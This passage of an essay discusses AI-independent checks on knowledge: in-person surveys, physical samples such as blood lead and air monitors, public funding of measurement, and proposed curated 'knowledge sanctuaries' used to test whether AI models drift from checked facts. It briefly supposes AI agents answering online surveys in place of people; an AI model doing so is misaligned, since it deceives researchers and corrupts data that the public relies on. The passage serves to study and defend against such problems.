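Some instruments, such as proof checkers in mathematics and in-person surveys, don't depend on AI models. An interviewer who visits a home can see that a person is answering the questions, which is hard to establish in an online survey. If both kinds of survey asked the same questions, and the share of people who say AI has weakened their memory fell online but not in person, AI agents might be answering the online survey. If the two figures stayed close, that would be evidence against this. The two surveys may reach different people, though. An interviewer could also use AI to invent answers, so supervisors would have to revisit some of the households.

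Physical measurements are already widely used. AI can't use persuasion to change the amount of lead in a blood sample. Air monitors beside factories could check the emissions figures that companies report. If an agency uses AI to clean its data, however, the software may discard real changes as errors. Keeping the raw readings, as NASA did with its doubtful ozone values, lets other people check whether this has happened. Physical samples reveal little about what people believe or how well they reason.

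Both kinds of measurement are expensive and rarely profitable, so they often depend on public money. Public funding protects them from an industry with something to hide, but it also exposes them to governments that may end or distort them, as happened with the Demographic and Health Surveys and China's harvest statistics. Having several independent funders would make it harder for any one of them to do this.

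### Knowledge sanctuaries

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests creating "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have checked. Libraries, universities and cultural organisations would maintain them as a reference for what is true. Unlike an archive of old text, a sanctuary would contain only what its curators had selected, and they could add new findings. The paper reports no trial of the idea.

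A sanctuary could help show whether AI systems were becoming less reliable. Each year, testers could ask the leading models 1,000 questions whose answers are in the sanctuary. If the models' answers drifted from the sanctuary's without new evidence to justify the change, errors would probably be accumulating. Steady agreement would be reassuring only about the subjects the sanctuary covered. If developers trained their models on the sanctuary, the models could keep agreeing with it while getting worse at everything else. The curators could prevent this by keeping part of the collection secret, but then the public could not consult that part.

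Checking the contents would take experts a lot of time, and curators who saved time by using the same AI models as everyone else could let in the same mistakes. People can also be wrong without AI. For example, a sanctuary built in 1960 would probably have listed the accepted "normal" level of lead in the human body as a fact. Curators would therefore also have to keep the original measurements and let outsiders challenge the conclusions experts drew from them.
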